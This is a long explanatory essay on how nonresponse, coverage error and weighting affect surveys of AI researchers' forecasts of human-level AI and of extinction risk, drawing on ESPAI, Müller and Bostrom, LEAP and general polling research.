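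One experiment compared two versions of the same poll. The first used the Pew Research Center's usual five-day method and had a response rate of 25%. The second took much longer and reached 50%. On 77 of 84 comparisons the results were statistically indistinguishable, and on the other seven they differed by 4 to 8 points. This is encouraging for surveys with low response rates, but half the people invited did not respond even to the longer version, and their absence could have biased both versions in the same way.

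A fairly high response rate doesn't guarantee an accurate estimate. A Belgian health survey had a 61% response rate, but its estimate of how many people were in poor health was 19% lower than the national census figure. The census was answered by 96.5% of people.

How much nonresponse biases a survey depends heavily on the subject of the question. According to the Pew Research Center, telephone polls with low response rates are substantially wrong about volunteering but not about party or religion. They overstate the share of adults who took part in a sports or recreation organisation in the past year by about 16 percentage points. The council's review offers the explanation that people who do volunteer work are also more willing to answer surveys. Responding is itself a small act of volunteering, so the trait the poll measures affects who takes part.

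In ESPAI, the closest equivalent to volunteering is interest in the future of AI, which the invitation announced as the survey's subject. Nonresponse is most likely to bias results on opinions that correlate with this interest. The 5% median among respondents who had given the subject little thought is evidence that interest alone did not produce the headline result. But the 59 studies cannot establish how biased ESPAI is, because they show that a low response rate can accompany a small bias and also include examples of large biases.

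### How much readier worried researchers would have to be

In the forum discussion of the 2023 results, lilly argued that response rates below about 70% generally raise concerns about bias, and that at 15% nobody could rule it out. Christiano asked her how large she thought the bias was. Both had a point, since bias can't be ruled out but the harm it does depends on its size.

His calculation starts from the 40% of respondents who put the chance of extinction or something similarly bad at 10% or more. The table adds the response rates that each assumption implies, given that 15% of all researchers with working addresses responded.

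| Worried researchers' readiness to respond, relative to others | Response rate, worried | Response rate, others | True share who are worried |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 33% | 11% | 18% |
| 2 times | 24% | 12% | 25% |
| 1.5 times | 20% | 13% | 31% |
| Equal | 15% | 15% | 40% |
| Two-thirds | 12% | 18% | 50% |

Christiano accepted that a fall from 40% to about 20% would be a significant revision, but thought it comparable to other sources of error in the survey. He put more weight on the argument that a ratio of 2 or 3 was unlikely. In the discussion under Grace's post, he wrote that even a twofold effect would imply "a very serious piranha problem". The phrase comes from a statistical argument that many large, independent influences on the same behaviour can't easily coexist, just as many piranhas can't share a tank. If an opinion only loosely related to the invitation could double someone's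 chance of responding, dozens of other traits should have similar effects, and together they would account for more variation in response than there is.

This is a good reason to expect a modest effect where the connection is indirect. The reason is weaker where the connection is direct, as it was with volunteering. Larger ratios have also occurred in surveys about AI. People at the conferences on artificial general intelligence replied to Müller and Bostrom's invitations at more than six times the rate of the Greek association. But the conference attendees knew the organisers, and the invitation named Bostrom's forthcoming book *Superintelligence*. ESPAI's invitation was vaguer, so opinion had less opportunity to affect who responded. A ratio of 3 is therefore hard to believe for that survey, but a ratio between 1 and 2 is quite possible.

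Christiano's estimate allowed for the case in the last row of the table, since he thought the true share might be 30% or 50%. He also raised the possibility that worried researchers who remembered the press coverage of earlier rounds would be more likely to respond, but he found it unclear which way such memories would push the result. A researcher annoyed by headlines about extinction might ignore the next invitation, or might answer it to bring the number down.

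### What a small correlation does to a large survey

The statistician Xiao-Li Meng derived a version of the second formula that makes the role of sample size explicit. Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, replaces each person's probability of responding with what actually happened, which is 1 if the data include the person's answer and 0 if they do not. Writing the covariance as a correlation times two standard deviations then gives:

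error = ρ × √[(1 − f) / f] × σ

Here ρ (rho) is the correlation between responding and the answer, f is the share of the population that responded, and σ (sigma) is the standard deviation of the answers in the population. The equation is exact and needs no assumption about how people came to respond. But it assumes that the recorded answers mean what they appear to mean, so it leaves out the effects of wording.

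For ESPAI 2023, f is 2,778 out of 18,459, or about 15%, which makes the middle factor 2.38. If 40% of the population holds some opinion, σ is √(0.4 × 0.6), or 0.49. A correlation of 0.05 then produces an error of:

0.05 × 2.38 × 0.49 = 0.058

The survey would report about 46% instead of 40%. A small difference in behaviour is enough to produce a correlation of 0.05. In this example, 17% of the people who hold the opinion respond, compared with 14% of the others.

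Meng's equation also shows how large a simple random sample would have the same typical error. Setting the squared error equal to the variance of a random sample, σ² / n, gives:

equivalent sample size = f / [(1 − f) × ρ²]

If the correlation (ρ) between being worried and responding were 0.05, the survey's 2,778 answers would be about as accurate as a random sample of 71 people. That would raise the usual 95% margin of error from under 2 percentage points to about 11. If worried researchers were 1.5 times as likely to respond, the ratio Christiano considered realistic, the correlation would be about 0.08 and the equivalent random sample about 25 people.

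The survey still has some value with an equivalent sample of 25, since the error behind that figure is about 9 points, the difference between 40% and 31%. But the published margins of error reflect only chance, so they are a poor guide to how close the results are to the opinions of everyone invited. Inviting more people would not reduce this error unless it also weakened the link between opinion and response.

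Meng applied the method to a survey about the 2016 US presidential election. He estimated a correlation of −0.005 between responding and reporting a vote for Donald Trump, as would occur if Trump's supporters were roughly a tenth less likely to report their choice. With that correlation, answers from 1% of eligible voters, about 2.3 million people, would be no more accurate than a random sample of about 400. In a population as small as ESPAI's, chance alone would produce correlations of around 0.007 even in a random sample, so a correlation of −0.005 would not noticeably reduce accuracy. The ratio of response rates is therefore a better guide than the correlation when comparing surveys of populations of very different sizes.

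### Large vaccine surveys that were wrong

Researchers can rarely calculate the correlation, because they would need to know the true answer. They could for COVID-19 vaccination in the United States, since the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) counted the doses. *Unrepresentative Big Surveys Significantly Overestimate US Vaccine Uptake* (Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues, 2021) compared these counts with three online surveys of American adults.

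| Survey | Typical number of answers | Overestimate by mid-May 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Delphi-Facebook | 250,000 a week | 17 points |
| Census Household Pulse | 75,000 per wave | 14 points |
| Axios-Ipsos | 1,000 per wave | 4 points |

The smallest survey, run by Ipsos, was the most accurate. Its 95% confidence intervals contained the CDC figure in 10 of 11 waves, while those of the Facebook survey were too narrow to see on a graph and far from the CDC figure. In April 2021, the Facebook survey was no more accurate than a random sample of fewer than 10 people. Ipsos recruited its panel by post from a list of home addresses and gave internet access to people who had none. The Facebook survey could reach only active users of the site, and the Census Bureau could reach only households for which it had an email address or mobile number.

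The errors therefore combined poor coverage with nonresponse. The comparison shows that a large, professionally run survey can be badly wrong, but not how much of either problem to expect in a survey of AI authors. The bias in the vaccine surveys also changed over time. Both large surveys were only a few points off in January, and the error grew as vaccination spread. This counts against one of Christiano's replies to lilly, that even a serious bias would interfere less with comparisons between questions or over time because the same bias would affect both sides.

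As response rates to American surveys fell over the years, volunteers became increasingly overrepresented among respondents. This probably hid a decline in volunteering that one would expect from other measures of community life.

ESPAI's forecast for HLMI moved 13 years earlier between 2022 and 2023, a period that included the release of ChatGPT. A change in who was willing to respond could account for some of that shift. The response rates were similar, at 17% and 15%, but the mix of respondents could still have changed. Grace and colleagues show that 2023 respondents who had published at the two original conferences answered much like the full sample. That rules out the addition of four new venues as the explanation, but not a change in which researchers from the original two chose to take part.

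### Asking the people who refused

The most direct way to learn what nonrespondents think is to contact them again. Müller and Bostrom worried that people who thought human-level AI was unlikely or a confused idea would not answer, so their invitation asked people to respond "even (or especially) if you think this exercise is futile or misguided". The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, who had argued since the 1960s that computers could not do what AI researchers promised, still refused. He told them, "I wouldn't think of responding to such a biased questionnaire", and called it a waste of time.

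Müller and Bostrom then chose 28 nonrespondents at random, 11 from the philosophy conference and 17 from the most-cited authors, and pressed them by personal email to answer. Three of them answered. The two from the most-cited group gave, on average, a 50% chance of HLMI by about 2025, about 25 years earlier than their group's median. The third, from the philosophy conference, expected HLMI earlier than the group's average but later than its median, and did not reach 90% confidence until roughly 170 years after the median date.

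Müller and Bostrom say that the sample is too small for a confident judgment, but that they found no support for the worry that nonrespondents expect HLMI later. This finding is almost no evidence against the worry, because three answers could easily have come out this way even if most nonrespondents did expect HLMI later. The follow-up also had a response rate of 11%, so it has the same nonresponse problem as the original survey. People who agree to answer after a personal email probably resemble the original respondents more than people like Dreyfus do. The National Research Council stresses that a follow-up survey needs a high response rate of its own, which makes such studies expensive.

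Dreyfus's refusal is in a way better evidence than the three answers. Judging by his published views, he would almost certainly have given very late dates or ticked "never", so at least one sceptical answer is missing because of the respondent's opinions. His refusal does not show how many others refused for the same reason.

In 2024, the ESPAI team included a link for people to explain why they declined to take part. AI Impacts reports that only 12 of the tens of thousands invited did so. Two of them said they declined partly to prevent the effects they expected from such research. One objected to advocacy for slowing AI progress, and the other to long-term risks drawing attention away from "systemic problems".

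AI Impacts takes this as a hint that perhaps 10% of nonrespondents don't respond because of their opinions, and says that even this would have only a small effect. If 10% of the nonrespondents in the 2023 survey would all have answered 0%, and the others think like the respondents, the share of researchers who give extremely bad outcomes at least a 5% chance would fall from 58% to 53%, and the median would still be 5%. But two out of 12 is closer to 17%, and at that rate the share would be just under half and the median slightly below 5%.

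Even if these 12 had been a random sample, two such answers would be compatible with any true rate from about 2% to 48%. People who click a link to explain why they declined may well have stronger objections than people who delete the email. But stated reasons can also hide the influence of opinion. As AI Impacts points out, someone who says they have no time might have made time if the subject worried them more.

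### Comparing who answered with who did not

Nonrespondents who don't explain why they declined can still be studied through public information, such as their publications and personal web pages. Grace and colleagues used this information to compare random samples of 369 respondents and 589 nonrespondents to the 2023 survey. They recorded each person's gender, region, PhD start year, citations, and whether they worked in industry or academia, making their best guess where the information was unclear. The table shows the largest differences between the samples alongside the opinions of respondents in each group.

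| Group | Participation | Opinions of those who responded |
|---|---|---|
| Industry researchers | 61% as common among respondents as among nonrespondents | Median extinction risk of 5%, the same as academics |
| Women | 66% as common among respondents as among nonrespondents | Less extreme expectations, both good and bad |
| Authors with over 1,000 citations | 69% of the overall response rate | 59% gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5% chance, against 58% of all respondents |
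| Researchers from Asia | 84% of the overall response rate | Median extinction risk of 10%, against 5% for North America and Europe; HLMI 11 years earlier |

The last row shows the opinions of people who took their first degree in Asia. In its FAQ, AI Impacts gives the 66% for women as a share of the overall response rate, but by the journal paper's definition it would be about 70%. This difference is small compared with the statistical uncertainty, which is large because only about one in ten people in either group was a woman. If the shares were 8% and 12%, for example, the ratio could plausibly be anywhere from about 45% to 100%.

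lilly had guessed that respondents would more often be junior and work in universities, and the comparison supports her on both counts. It gives less support to her conclusion, because these groups differ so little in their opinions about risk. Women's views differ more, but there are too few women in the field for their absence to matter much. If women were 10% of researchers and 7% of respondents, and a view were 10 points less common among them than among men, the published share would be off by 0.3 points.

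Researchers from Asia are numerous enough that their low participation shifts the results the other way, toward later dates and lower risk. They made up about 39% of the people who gave a date for HLMI and stated where they had studied. If they had responded at the average rate, they would have made up about 46%. The regions' forecasts differ by 11 years, so this larger share would make the overall forecast a little under a year earlier. It would also raise the estimates of risk slightly.

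Seniority is more complicated than the table shows. Opinions about risk vary little with citation count but do vary with time in the field. Only 48% of respondents with at least 20 years in their current field put the chance of extremely bad outcomes at 5% or more, so this group's median is below 5%. If these researchers were also less likely to respond, the survey overstates concern across the field as a whole.

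The more serious limitation is that the comparison covers only publicly available traits. Grace and colleagues report that most of these traits had no statistically significant association with opinions about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), so comparing them is a poor way to detect whether researchers' opinions affected who responded. Worried researchers could be twice as likely to respond as unconcerned ones of the same age, sex and employer, and the comparison would not reveal it.

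Adjusting a survey for demographics can leave large errors if respondents differ from nonrespondents within the same demographic group, as polls on volunteering and vaccination have shown. People who do volunteer work are more willing to answer surveys than others in their demographic groups, so the adjustment does not remove the error. The Household Pulse survey matched the adult population on education and race after adjustment, but Bradley and colleagues found that it still overestimated COVID-19 vaccination by 14 percentage points. The ESPAI comparison is good evidence that an imbalance between academic and industry researchers, or between regions, did not create the 5% median, but it is weak evidence about whether sceptics declined to respond.

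### Reasons for bias in either direction

The published risk estimates could be too high because people who work on AI safety are keen to take part, while some researchers who find talk of extinction silly or harmful refuse. Both effects are documented, but the first group is small and the size of the second is unknown.

Other mechanisms would make the estimates of risk too low, though only the regional imbalance is supported by data. An invitation to discuss the future of AI progress should appeal to people who are excited about that progress, and some of them will expect it to go well. Researchers who are worried may see little point in spending a quarter of an hour on a questionnaire, or may be too busy working on the problem.

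If sceptics like Dreyfus stay away and enthusiasts for progress take part, both effects make the forecast dates too early. Researchers from Asia are underrepresented, which makes the dates later, but by less than a year.

Opposite biases can also cancel in the median but still shift the average. Imagine that 10% of researchers would put the risk of extinction at 60%, another 10% would say 0%, and the remaining 80% would say 5%. The median is 5% and the average is 10%. If researchers in the first two groups are twice as likely to respond as the rest, the median stays at 5% but the average rises to about 13%. ESPAI's average of 16.2% on the broad extinction question depends heavily on a minority who gave high probabilities, so this kind of selection can distort it more than the median of 5%.

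## Choosing experts from conference lists, and the alternatives

Even if all 18,459 researchers with working addresses had answered the 2023 ESPAI, the results would have described only the views of people who published at six venues in 2022. Whether that is a problem depends on whose opinion the reader wants. Margaret Mitchell wanted the ethics conferences included, and others might add company engineers, economists or professional forecasters.

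### What a list of authors leaves out

Coverage error takes the same form as nonresponse bias:

coverage error = (share of the target population missing from the list) × (average of those on it − average of those missing)

Suppose half of all AI researchers are missing from a list, and 40% of those on it and 60% of the rest hold a certain view. The error is 0.5 × (40 − 60), or −10 percentage points, so a survey of the list would find 40% when the true share is 50%. Reminders and payments can't reduce this error, because they reach only people on the list.

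The ESPAI 2023 surveyors know that 85% of the people they contacted did not respond, though not how those people's answers would have differed. For coverage, they know neither the share of people missing from their list nor how those people's answers would differ, because nobody has counted the world's AI researchers. Both also depend on the target population. If the target is authors at the six venues, ESPAI's list misses only the 8% whose addresses the team could not find. If the target is AI researchers, it misses everyone who works on AI without publishing at those venues. If the target is people who can judge what AI will do to society, it misses most economists, social scientists and risk specialists, and includes many authors whose work has nothing to do with the question. Only 7.6% of respondents told Grace and colleagues that they had given a great deal of thought to when HLMI would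 arrive.

Conference lists are popular because they are public and have a known length. Anyone can look up who published at NeurIPS in 2022, so a critic can rebuild the list and check that the surveyors did not pick people likely to give a particular answer. Surveyors also need the list's length to calculate a response rate. They still have to choose the venues, but that is a single decision that everyone can see.

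However, the rule favours researchers who publish often. If someone publishes an average of r papers a year at the chosen venues, at random times, their chance of being on the list for a given year is 1 − e^(−r). That is 95% for someone who averages three papers a year and 39% for someone who averages one every two years.

Every author of a paper also goes on the list, so a team of 12 can add 12 names with one paper. This favours large groups that publish, while a company that keeps its research secret adds nobody. It also favours junior researchers. If a professor writes five papers in a year, each with a different student, the list gains five students and one professor. Consistent with this, respondents had spent a median of five years in their main area of AI, though lower participation by senior researchers probably also contributed.

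### Four lists in one survey

Müller and Bostrom gave the same questionnaire to four groups, so their survey offers a rare chance to see how much the choice of list matters. In the table, the dates and the superintelligence figures are medians, and the outcome figures are average probabilities.

| | Philosophy and theory of AI | Artificial general intelligence | Greek AI association | 100 most-cited authors |
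|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replies | 43 | 72 | 26 | 29 |
| Response rate | 49% | 65% | 10% | 29% |
| 50% chance of HLMI by | 2048 | 2040 | 2050 | 2050 |
| 90% chance of HLMI by | 2080 | 2065 | 2093 | 2070 |
| Superintelligence within 30 years of HLMI | 60% | 90% | 55% | 50% |
| Good or extremely good outcome | 41% | 53% | 61% | 60% |
| Extremely bad outcome | 18% | 24% | 6% | 8% |

The groups nearly agreed on when HLMI would have a 50% chance of existing, but disagreed about its consequences. Respondents from the two sets of conferences gave an extremely bad outcome an average probability of about 22%, compared with 7% for the Greek association and the most-cited authors combined. If a team had had access to only one pair of lists, the level of concern it reported would have depended heavily on which pair, though its HLMI forecast would have been much the same.

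Müller and Bostrom call the two conference groups "theoretical" and the other two "technical". This distinction doesn't explain the gap well, because they also write that the vast majority of people at the conferences on artificial general intelligence do technical work. Enthusiasm for general AI doesn't explain it well either, since the philosophy conference drew many critics of claims about easy progress. The two conference groups shared a willingness to attend an event about the prospects of AI, and a connection to the surveyors. Differences in who refused within each group may also have contributed to the gap.

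Even a small, specialised list can include people the questions don't suit. About 15 of the 88 people on the philosophy list had come for a workshop on philosophy and the web, and some of the nonrespondents were from that workshop.

### From two venues to six

AI Impacts tested ESPAI's list in 2023, when it added four venues to the original two. Of the 3,270 people who opened the questionnaire, 1,895 had published in at least one of the original venues and 1,375 only in the new ones. Grace and colleagues compared the two groups' forecasts for 38 milestones and found that they differed by less than half a year on 33. The 50% dates for HLMI differed by about three months. The largest gap was six years, for full automation of labor, which is small for a date more than 90 years away.

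The journal paper describes this comparison in two ways. The table caption compares the original venues with the new ones, but the main text compares the original venues with the full sample, 58% of which is authors from those venues. If the main text is right, the differences between the original and new venues would be roughly 2.4 times the reported ones, or about seven months for HLMI and 15 years for full automation. The HLMI forecast would still hardly depend on which venues the team chose.

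The table only covers dates. The evidence that authors at the new venues are equally worried about extinction is less direct, and comes from the similar medians in 2022 and 2023.

The comparison also provides little evidence about the views of people who haven't published in any of the six venues. The venues publish similar kinds of research, and 529 of the people who opened the questionnaire had published in both an old venue and a new one. Engineers who never publish and economists who study automation belong to neither group, so agreement between the groups can't show what they think.

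Surveys using other lists of computer scientists have produced less similar results, although their questions also differed. Grace and colleagues cite a 2022 survey of authors at computational linguistics conferences, in which 327 of a target population of 6,323 took part. Only 36% agreed that decisions made by AI could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as all-out nuclear war. In ESPAI a year later, 41% put the chance of extinction or something similar within 100 years at 10% or more, a stronger claim than calling it plausible. A 2023 survey of 216 computer science professors found 72% optimistic about where AI would end up and 17% pessimistic.

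Grace and colleagues describe their results as "broadly in line with previous expert surveys", but add that those surveys "differ substantially from each other". With so much variation, almost any result would be in line with some earlier survey.

### Recruiting by topic, reputation or profession

Surveyors who want to reach experts missing from author lists have to find them another way. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports interviews with researchers about AI that improves AI. *CFR Surveyed 350 Experts About AI's Future. Here Are the Takeaways* (Brandt and Segal) summarises a survey about the world order in 2035 by the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), an American think tank. The table compares these two groups of respondents with ESPAI's and four other recent groups.

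| Group | Date | Recruitment | Number | One result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESPAI | Oct. 2023 | Authors at six venues | 1,321 | Median of 5% for extinction or similar from AI |
| Field and colleagues | Aug.–Sept. 2025 | Literature searches, workshops, contacts and recommendations | 25 of 182 invited | 20 named automated AI research among the most severe and urgent AI risks |
| Saeri and colleagues | Sept.–Nov. 2025 | Database, nominations, public form, professional networks | 272 | Average of 21.5% for a catastrophe from dangerous AI capabilities by 2030 |
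| AI safety leaders | Feb. 2026 | People attending an invitation-only summit | 59 | Median of 25% for extinction or permanent disempowerment by 2100 |
| Kestin and Soares | March 2026 | Audience at a public talk | 89 | Median between 40% and 60% for extinction or similar from AI |
| LEAP, run by the Forecasting Research Institute | April–May 2026 | Standing panel of scientists, industry leaders, policy researchers and economists | 339 in its first report | Median of 80% for AGI before 2100 |
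| Brandt and Segal | 2026 | Foreign policy experts | 350 | 46% expect only a few actors to be able to build frontier AI in 2035 |

The medians of 5%, 25% and about 50% come from different questions. The safety leaders estimated the risk of extinction or disempowerment from any cause, not just AI. Kestin and Soares told their audience to assume that AI companies proceed "largely unimpeded by external intervention" and offered seven ranges instead of an empty box. Both groups also answered more than two years after ESPAI, following rapid progress in AI.

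Recruitment probably matters more than any of these differences. The Harvard talk was about a book called *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and half of the audience's estimates were already that high before the speaker began. People who already took the danger seriously were probably more inclined to come. Within the audience, the 25 people from academia did not differ significantly from the other 64, and people who knew the arguments well started with estimates similar to newcomers'. Selection was stronger at the summit, because its organisers invited people who lead work on existential risk, and the published figures cover only those who agreed to share their answers.

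Saeri and colleagues chose specialists in harm from AI. Each needed at least two years in a relevant job or three substantial contributions to research on AI governance and risk. The team could count invitations for only two of its four recruitment channels, where 163 of 826 people (20%) took part. The remaining 109 or so came through a public form or professional networks, for which no response rate exists. Saeri and colleagues warn that volunteers may be more worried than other experts, and that rating only their own speciality may heighten experts' concern further.

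Their 21.5% figure is also for a much milder event than extinction, since just over a million deaths would count. They note that forecasting tournaments with a threshold of 800 million deaths produced estimates of 0.01% to 0.35% for 2030.

Dates are equally hard to compare, because nearly every team defines AGI differently. The safety leaders gave a median of 2033 for AI that can fully automate more than 90% of jobs in the 2025 economy. LEAP's experts gave 2050, assuming it happens by 2100, for a system that outperforms strong professionals at non-physical work. In an earlier survey, Field defined AGI as AI that does scientific and engineering research better than the best human scientists. The safety leaders' definition includes physical jobs, which should make their date later than LEAP's, so the difference in definitions is unlikely to explain why their date is 17 years earlier.

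The CFR results cannot be compared with ESPAI's, but headlines about what "experts" expect from AI make the two easy to confuse. CFR's *How Experts Think AI Will Change the Global Balance of Power* describes the respondents as foreign policy leaders with knowledge of AI, security studies, governance, civil society and law. Over 80% of them expected AI governance to be fragmented, and only 5% thought domestic institutions would keep up with AI.

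Another think tank, the Institute for Security and Technology (IST), surveyed 111 national security professionals for its *AI and the Future of National Security*. IST's *Safety Takes a Back Seat* reports that 61% thought the probability of an AI-induced catastrophe had reached the threshold they would set for continuing to push for American leadership in AI. Each respondent set their own threshold, so two people could give the same answer with very different probabilities in mind.

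### Researchers inside frontier companies

The interviews by Field and colleagues are some of the best evidence that leaving out company staff could matter. Seven of the 25 interviewees worked at companies that build the most capable language models, four had left such companies, and nine were academics. Most of the current employees saw a fairly clear path to AI that automates AI research. The academics were more divided, and several expected major obstacles.

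Company employees also said that they regularly talked at work about AI improving itself, and that their leaders encouraged this. One interviewee said that people who raised the subject in universities risked being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot".

The interviewees had competing explanations. Some at the companies thought they had learned from watching progress up close, as earlier predictions of failure proved wrong. Others pointed out that people who already believe in rapid progress are more likely to join these companies. Sceptics added that the companies have a reason to exaggerate because they depend on investors. A list without these employees lacks useful information if the first explanation is right, and mainly lacks a group with different opinions if the others are. Either way, it misrepresents AI researchers as a whole.

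ESPAI found no such divide between industry and academia on extinction. But its industry category includes companies of every kind, and everyone in it had recently published, so the finding is weak evidence about staff at the leading companies who don't publish. The interviews were also mainly about the path to automated research, not the chance of extinction.

The interviews cannot show how large the divide is. Field and colleagues found seven of the interviewees by searching for papers with terms such as "intelligence explosion" and "recursive self-improvement", so most people they reached this way had already thought about the subject. Ten more came through professional contacts or earlier interviewees, whom the team asked to recommend people who might disagree with them. Choosing people this way works well for collecting a range of arguments, but not for estimating how common each one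 is. Twenty of the 25 interviewees saw automated research as one of the most severe risks, but this does not mean that 80% of AI researchers do, and Field and colleagues do not claim a consensus.

### Builders, specialists in effects, and forecasters

The choice of list reflects a disagreement about who counts as an expert on the future of AI. Experts could be people who build AI, people who study its effects, or people with a record of accurate forecasts.

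Grace and colleagues accept that their respondents are experts in AI research, not forecasting, and that specialists have often predicted poorly even in their own subjects. They still consider AI researchers among the people best placed to make an informed guess, because these researchers know the technology and have watched it develop. They add that the average of many rough guesses can be fairly accurate. Averaging works when the errors are independent and cancel out, but it does not correct a mistaken assumption that most people on a list share. Shared mistakes are more likely if those people have similar training and read the same papers.

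Saeri and colleagues chose specialists in risk because telling 24 kinds of harm apart requires knowledge that general forecasters lack. They acknowledge that such specialists may be less well calibrated, so events they call 10% likely may happen more or less often than 10% of the time. Specialists also tend to give extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than superforecasters do.

Ezra Karger's 2022 tournament shows how large that gap can be. According to Grace and colleagues, AI specialists gave a median estimate of 3% for human extinction from AI by 2100, while specialists in nuclear and biological risks gave 2% and experts on existential risk in general gave 4.75%. The superforecasters' median was 0.38%. The three specialist groups were small and their estimates uncertain, and the 95% confidence interval for the AI specialists ran from 0.49% to 10%. Even so, expertise in AI seems to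 have mattered less than whether a person was a specialist or a forecaster.

Superforecasters were less sceptical than experts on at least one question about AI progress. In 2026, LEAP asked when an AI model would succeed at least 80% of the time on software tasks that take a human expert eight hours or more. The median superforecaster said 2028 and the median expert said 2030. Superforecasters' lower estimates of extinction risk in the tournament may therefore reflect doubt that powerful AI would kill everyone more than doubt that it will arrive soon, although the tournament and LEAP may have asked different people at different times.

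A record of good forecasts does not guarantee accuracy on AI either. LEAP also asked how long a task AI could complete with 80% success by the end of 2026. Experts predicted 3.4 hours and superforecasters 3.5. An Anthropic model had reached 3.1 hours by 8 May, before the survey closed and with more than seven months of the year left, so both groups probably underestimated progress. Kestin and Soares note that AI became good enough to win the International Mathematical Olympiad over a decade earlier than forecasters had predicted in 2021.

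Many of the questions also require more than one kind of expertise. Brandt and Segal suggest that the foreign policy experts split over who will control frontier AI because they disagree about whether progress will keep requiring ever more computing power, which AI researchers know more about than diplomats do. Conversely, the chance of extinction depends partly on how governments and companies respond to danger, and publishing at NeurIPS gives no special insight into that.

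The right list therefore depends on the survey's purpose. A surveyor who wants to know what AI researchers believe needs a representative sample of them, whether or not they forecast well. Accuracy matters much more than representativeness if the goal is to predict what will happen, and a small panel with a good forecasting record may then be more useful than thousands of authors. Near-term questions like LEAP's let surveyors compare the accuracy of different groups within months. Estimates of extinction by 2100 can't be checked this way, so the choice between 3% and 0.38% depends on how well skill at short-term forecasting carries over to an unprecedented event.

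## What statistical correction can and cannot repair

Surveyors can try to estimate how the 15,681 researchers who did not respond to ESPAI would have answered, but any estimate requires an assumption about their opinions. Methods that assume little produce very wide ranges. Narrowing the range to a single figure requires stronger assumptions, which are hard to check.

Checking a statistical correction requires the true answers of people who never replied, which almost no survey team has. Norway's national statistics agency was an exception. In April 2020, it invited a random sample of 10,000 adults to a survey about work during the first COVID-19 lockdown. About 47% of the people it approached online took part, and the agency held employment and earnings records for everyone. *Selection in Surveys* (Dutz, Huitfeldt and colleagues, 2021) used these records to test a series of corrections.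 The uncorrected survey overrepresented workers, since 65% of respondents had a job before the lockdown, compared with 57% of the population.

### Bounds that assume nothing about nonrespondents

The economist Charles Manski proposed filling in the most extreme answers that nonrespondents could have given. If a share r of those invited respond, and a share p of the respondents hold some opinion, then:

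lowest possible share = r × p

highest possible share = r × p + (1 − r)

In ESPAI 2023, 15% of those invited responded. If 40% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance of catastrophe, the share among everyone invited lies between 6% and 91%. The range is 85 points wide because 85% did not respond, and replacing the 40% with another figure would shift the range without narrowing it. Only 6% of the people reached answered the survey by Dreksler and colleagues, so an opinion held by 40% of respondents could be held by anywhere from 2% to 96% of the people reached. In Norway, the bounds for employment ran from 30% to 83%, a range that contained the true figure but was so wide that a government could have guessed it without a survey.

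Nonresponse leaves a median even more uncertain than a share. When fewer than half of those invited respond, as in ESPAI, the median opinion of everyone invited could be anywhere from 0% to 100% without some assumption about the nonrespondents. The lower bound on the share is more useful, since even 6% is enough to refute the belief that nobody in the field is worried.

Nonrespondents are unlikely to all agree with one another, so a reader can narrow the range by assuming a limit on how much they differ from respondents. If the share holding an opinion differs by at most d points between the two groups, the true share is within (1 − r) × d points of the published one, where r is the response rate. The table applies this to ESPAI 2023.

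| Largest difference allowed | True share giving at least a 10% chance (40% of respondents) | True share giving at least a 5% chance (58% of respondents) |
|---|---|---|
| No limit | 6–91% | 9–94% |
| 20 points | 23–57% | 41–75% |
| 10 points | 32–48% | 49–66% |
| 5 points | 36–44% | 54–62% |

The last column shows that the 5% median holds as long as nonrespondents are no more than about 9 percentage points less likely than respondents to give extremely bad outcomes a 5% chance. The Norwegian figures imply that respondents and nonrespondents differed by about 15 points on employment, in a survey with three times ESPAI's response rate. A difference of 9 points is therefore quite possible here, though it could go in either direction.

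Any team that knows how many people it invited can publish such a table, but Saeri and colleagues do not know this for part of their panel.

### Weighting by known traits

Weighting makes the respondents resemble the people invited. In post-stratification, the simplest form of weighting, the analyst sorts people into groups and gives each respondent a weight equal to their group's share of the people invited divided by its share of respondents.

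Authors with at least 1,000 citations responded to ESPAI at 69% of the overall rate. For illustration, we can suppose that they made up 20% of the researchers it reached.

| | At least 1,000 citations | Fewer citations | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of those invited (assumed) | 20% | 80% | 100% |
| Share of respondents | 13.8% | 86.2% | 100% |
| Weight | 1.45 | 0.93 | – |
| Gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5% chance | 59.0% | 57.6% | 57.8% before weighting, 57.9% after |

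After weighting, each highly cited author counts 1.5 times as much as each of the others, but the estimate barely changes because the two groups have nearly the same opinions. Weighting by a trait changes an estimate only if that trait is related to both who responds and what they think.

Two other weighting methods handle many traits at once. In raking, the analyst adjusts the weights until the sample matches the known totals for one trait, then does the same for the next, and repeats the cycle until all the totals match. In inverse response propensity weighting, the analyst uses a statistical model to predict each person's chance of responding based on their traits, then weights each respondent by the inverse of that chance, so someone with a 10% chance counts twice as much as someone with a 20% chance.

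All of these methods assume that, within each group, the people who answer think like the people who do not. In the example, each highly cited respondent represents about ten invited people, and each of the other respondents represents about six. If the highly cited authors who answered were unusually worried about AI, weighting would give their opinions more influence and increase the error.

Something similar happened in Norway. In the part of the sample with the highest response rate, the unweighted survey overstated the share of people who lost their jobs by 2.1 percentage points. After Dutz and colleagues weighted the answers by age, gender, schooling and immigration status, the error grew to 4.6 points. They tried many other ways of adjusting for known traits, including machine learning, but substantial bias remained each time.

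Weighting did slightly better in an American test. In *For Weighting Online Opt-In Samples, What Matters Most?*, Mercer, Lau and Kennedy (2018) compared results from more than 30,000 interviews with people who had signed up to take online surveys with trusted government figures on 24 questions. The average error was 8.4 points before weighting, and no method brought it below 6 points, a reduction of about 30%.

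The choice of traits mattered more than the choice of method. Adding political traits, such as party and voter registration, to basic demographics cut the average error by a further 1.4 points, while complex methods never improved on raking by more than 0.3 points. The political traits helped most on questions about political engagement. Demographic weights cut the average error on those questions by only 2.9 points, from 22.3, while weights that also included the political traits cut it to 10.6.

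With raking, increasing the sample from 2,000 to 8,000 interviews reduced the average margin of error from 1.8 points to 0.5, but the average error stayed at 6.3 points.

ESPAI started from a list of named people instead of volunteers, so these figures do not show how large its error is. The finding about traits is still relevant, because an author's citations and employer probably reveal as little about their views on AI risk as age and region reveal about political engagement. Having signed a public statement on AI risk or published on AI safety would be a closer equivalent to party membership, and a team could look that up for both respondents and nonrespondents.

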